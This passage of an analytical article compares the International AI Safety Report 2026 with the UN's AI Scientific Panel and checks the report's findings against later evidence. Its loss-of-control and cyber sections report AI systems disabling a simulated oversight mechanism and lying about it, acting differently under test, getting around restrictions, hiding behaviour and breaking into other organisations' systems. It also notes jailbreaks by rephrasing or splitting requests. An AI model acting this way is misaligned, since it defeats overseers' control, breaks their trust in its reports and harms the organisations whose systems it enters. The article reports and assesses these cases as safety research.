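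The American complaint about transparency has some basis. The UN publishes its criteria, which include expertise, geography and gender balance, but its FAQ doesn't explain how reviewers weighed them when narrowing 2,600 people to 40. But governments' choices for Bengio's panel are no more open, since each government can nominate whomever it likes without giving a reason.

The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two share a nationality. They must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the UN has no right to review or approve their findings. Governments still had some influence over who was chosen, because the selection process took member states' nominations into account.

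The UN panel's members are also responsible for their own annual report, so in that respect they are more like Bengio's writers than like the nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel.

Four members of the UN's panel worked on the 2026 edition: Bengio, Ravindran, and the Senior Advisers Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Only Ravindran also sits on the report's expert panel. A fifth member of the UN's panel, Hoda Heidari, helped write the January 2025 edition.

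Amandeep Gill also has a place in both processes. He holds the UN's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, and he and his office coordinate the secretariat of the UN Scientific Panel. The UN maintains that the secretariat supports the scientific work but doesn't direct it. According to Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments had been wary of leaving the secretariat to Gill's office and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. The secretariat does include staff from two other agencies, but Gill's office still coordinates it.

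### What each method gains and loses

Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks that the science of any panel of this kind loses credibility if governments are too involved, but that governments may ignore the results if they have no part in it. The developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the UN panel and more say over nominations, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

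Many of those richer countries already had nominees on Bengio's panel, but the nominees can comment on the text without controlling it, so this is less inconsistent than it looks. The panel gives at least 15 officials an early look at the evidence and a chance to question it, and some of them can then explain it to the ministers they work for. The UN panel has no equivalent group of government readers and instead presents its work to all member states at the annual Global Dialogue.

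The UN's method draws members from more of the world. Seats on Bengio's panel are based on the countries invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit, so Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries with seats. Eight members of the UN panel come from African countries, although several of them work in Europe or North America. The UN panel also has Russian and Iranian members, while neither country has a seat on Bengio's panel.

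But members who serve in a personal capacity can still have other interests. Oweke counts four UN panel members whose main job is at a big American technology company. Going by the UN's list, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Disclosure rules can reveal such ties, but they don't settle whether a member should take part when the panel assesses those companies.

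The UN panel also began with fewer rules. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for it, so the members had to work out their own procedures while preparing their first report. At the February vote, the British delegate urged the panel to decide and publish how it would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. The UK had published rules on most of these points for Bengio's report two years earlier.

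The UN panel is protected against the kind of withdrawal that Bengio's panel suffered because the Assembly appoints its members. The US could end its part in the *International AI Safety Report* by not nominating anyone to the report's panel. It voted against the UN panel and lost, and that panel's two American members, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, have terms until February 2029.

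## What the 2026 report concludes, and how it stands now

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest sources are now a year old. It also covers fewer subjects than the previous edition, because Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on emerging risks.

Their main reason was that scientists understand AI least at the frontier of its capabilities, so a careful review helps policymakers most there. They also cited the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which linked the frontier to misuse, control and cybersecurity. They expected other bodies, including the UN Scientific Panel, to cover AI's wider social effects. That panel had no members when the report came out, but its *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, includes the environment and human rights among its seven subjects. The division of labour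 has therefore worked at least in part.

Ciarán Seoighe had already asked for broader coverage in his notes on the interim report. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South. He called for fair access to computing power and data. He also listed concentration of power among the report's subjects, though the report has no section on it.

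The report does not apply this boundary strictly. It still covers some familiar harms, such as fraud and fake sexual imagery, and its chapter on capabilities includes some evidence of bias. In one study cited there, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

To show how uncertain the future is, the team added four scenarios that the OECD had developed.

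| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can manage longer tasks but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the doubling of chip power about every two years |
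| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks but mostly lag behind them at physical ones | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The scenarios cover such a wide range that almost any outcome would fit, so they are more useful for contingency planning than for prediction.

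Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. They also expected driverless vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance.

In a separate pilot study, participants estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two years in the near future. AI forecasting experts put it at 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) at 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

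The report has two figures for how much more computing power developers could use to train the largest models by 2030, one of 125 times as much and the other of about 3,000 times. Both fit fivefold growth each year, the first over three years and the second over five, so they probably start from different dates.

### The main findings

Bengio and colleagues describe AI's capabilities as "jagged". By late 2025, leading models scored over 80% on graduate-level science questions, but they could miscount the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could keep an agent from completing its task.

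The report's best-known measure of progress comes from a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, who compared how long software tasks take human professionals with how often AI agents complete them. Agents succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person half an hour. A year earlier, they reached that rate only on tasks of under ten minutes. They succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a person just over two hours. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

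At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, a figure that seems to cover only ChatGPT. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

The best-known figure on cyberattacks is that one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that organisers had planted in real software for a competition. This was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The system also found some vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. A summary in the report adds that the system placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, but the fuller account does not mention this ranking, which may come from another event.

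OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra biological safeguards in 2025. None of them had shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon, but they couldn't rule it out. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures.

Safety testing also became harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and could behave differently in each. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, mostly voluntarily.

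National studies in the US and Denmark found no effect of AI on overall employment. Other studies found that employment fell among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can do or assist with. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, but demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%.

### How strong the evidence is

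The evidence for some of these risks comes from events in the world, and for others mostly from laboratories or models of the future.

| Subject | Evidence from real use | Evidence from tests or models |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake sexual imagery | Well documented, but with little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is | – |
| Manipulation | Documented but not widespread | Experiments in which AI-written content persuades as well as human writing |
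| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Competitions and benchmarks |
| Biological weapons | Little public data | Knowledge tests and harmless stand-in tasks |
| Loss of control | Some unintended behaviour, well short of loss of control | Laboratory studies and theory |
| Jobs | National statistics and freelance markets | Economists' models of more capable AI |

Much of what outsiders know about hackers' real-world use of AI comes from AI companies' own security analyses. These analyses show that attackers use AI, but not that AI has caused more attacks, since better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks.

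The most direct evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons would come from an uplift study, which gives some people AI and others only the internet and compares how well they do. Running one on a real weapon could break national law or an international treaty, so researchers use harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. A good result on such a task doesn't show whether a novice could obtain the materials for a weapon and carry out every step.

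Tests can also exaggerate how useful AI is in practice, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". In one study, experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks.

### The evidence dilemma and layered safeguards

Because AI changes faster than researchers can measure its effects, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful rules. If they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. The report doesn't settle which mistake would be worse. The answer probably differs by risk, since a government can correct a poor labelling rule later but can't undo an epidemic.

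The UN Scientific Panel described a similar problem in July, but its summary of the *Preliminary Report* stresses only the danger of waiting. The summary's central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, is blunter than the February report's description of safeguards as improving but still significantly limited.

The February report's practical answer is "defence-in-depth", which means using several imperfect safeguards together. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. Society can prepare for whatever gets through, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would pass all three.

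Real safeguards are unlikely to fail so independently. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and the same trick may defeat both a model and the filter around it. The approach is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can more easily remove these models' safeguards and use them unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall a model after release.

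### The length of tasks agents can complete

The half-hour figure is out of date. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described agents completing much longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

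The two results are not directly comparable. Kwa and colleagues measured the length of tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time, while METR's statement describes what agents can do on one kind of task. Recreating a program probably also suits AI, because the original defines exactly what the copy has to do.

The trend has held or sped up. According to a news story by Le Poidevin, the UN panel's July report put the doubling time for task complexity at four to seven months. Even at the faster rate, a task length of half an hour in late 2025 would have grown to only a few hours by June 2026. The MirrorCode results therefore suggest that the task was unusually favourable, that progress was faster than either rate implies, or both.

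They also make the OECD's first scenario, in which AI in 2030 handles tasks of a few hours, look too pessimistic for well-specified software work. The report's warning about messier work is harder to dismiss. The report noted that the benchmark tasks did not involve incomplete information or the need to coordinate with others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, which is consistent with this warning.

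### Cyber capability

The report was right that AI's hacking abilities were growing, but its account of what AI can do without human help quickly became outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

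That is a change from February, when the strongest evidence was about finding flaws and writing code. Finding a flaw and using it to break in are separate stages of an attack, and defenders also benefit from finding flaws because they can fix them. Progress in exploiting flaws is therefore more worrying, though it can also help defenders work out which ones to fix first.

Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. The closest case was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people made the critical decisions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access,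 but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Nobody intended to attack those organisations, and unauthorised access is only part of many attacks. Still, the cases suggest that AI can carry out a real break-in without a person guiding it. They also illustrate the evidence dilemma, because one happened in January 2026, before the report came out, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

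It was uncertain in February whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and it still is. Neither Epoch AI's review nor Anthropic's incidents show how many attacks defenders have prevented.

### Early-career jobs

The findings on employment have held up best. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*. They found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Bengio and colleagues described the same pattern of little effect overall but a concentrated effect on people starting their careers.

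It is less clear how much of the gap AI has caused. Jobs that AI can do may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much employers hired for them before ChatGPT and how strongly the wider economy affects them. The 19% is also a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs.

Economists still disagree about how AI will ultimately affect jobs and wages. Some expect new kinds of work to replace what AI automates, while others expect wages and employment to fall substantially if AI surpasses people at nearly everything. Data from a period without widespread displacement can't show what would happen in that case.

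### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They defined this narrowly, as AI operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. They thought it would require capable systems, a tendency to use those capabilities against people's intentions, and an environment that gives the systems the chance.

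Most of the evidence on the first two came from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that such behaviour was still rudimentary and that agents could not operate on their own long enough to escape control.

When the report was discussed at the Delhi summit, Bengio was asked what had changed since 2025. He pointed to agents that run for long periods with access to credentials and the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). In July, the UN panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions, the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported.

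That summer, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions, tried to hide some of their behaviour, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel examined the case in its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and noted that no person had directed the individual steps. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio argued that all three conditions were now present together in a real system.

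The conditions are essentially those in the February report, but the brief defines loss of control more broadly, as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they later regain control easily. The agents' behaviour raises doubts about control in this wider sense, but it doesn't meet the February definition because people stopped it. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and warned that stopping these agents doesn't prove that people could stop more capable ones.

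Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. They worried that attention to loss of control would push aside established ideas about company liability. The panel acknowledged that the companies had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the two explanations are compatible. Better security might have kept the agents contained, but poor security doesn't explain why they tried to get out or to hide what they were doing.

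METR's work supports the February judgement more directly, though with large reservations. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

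Their review was also fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. This review covered catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research, and METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk. Bengio and colleagues had warned that automated AI research could bring loss of control closer.

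The February statement therefore probably still held in July 2026 under its strict definition, at least for Anthropic's models. But the evidence that agents could undermine restrictions no longer came only from laboratory studies. METR's two reviews cannot settle whether the statement holds for models released since July, and they don't cover other companies' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but that assessment ended before the summer's incidents.
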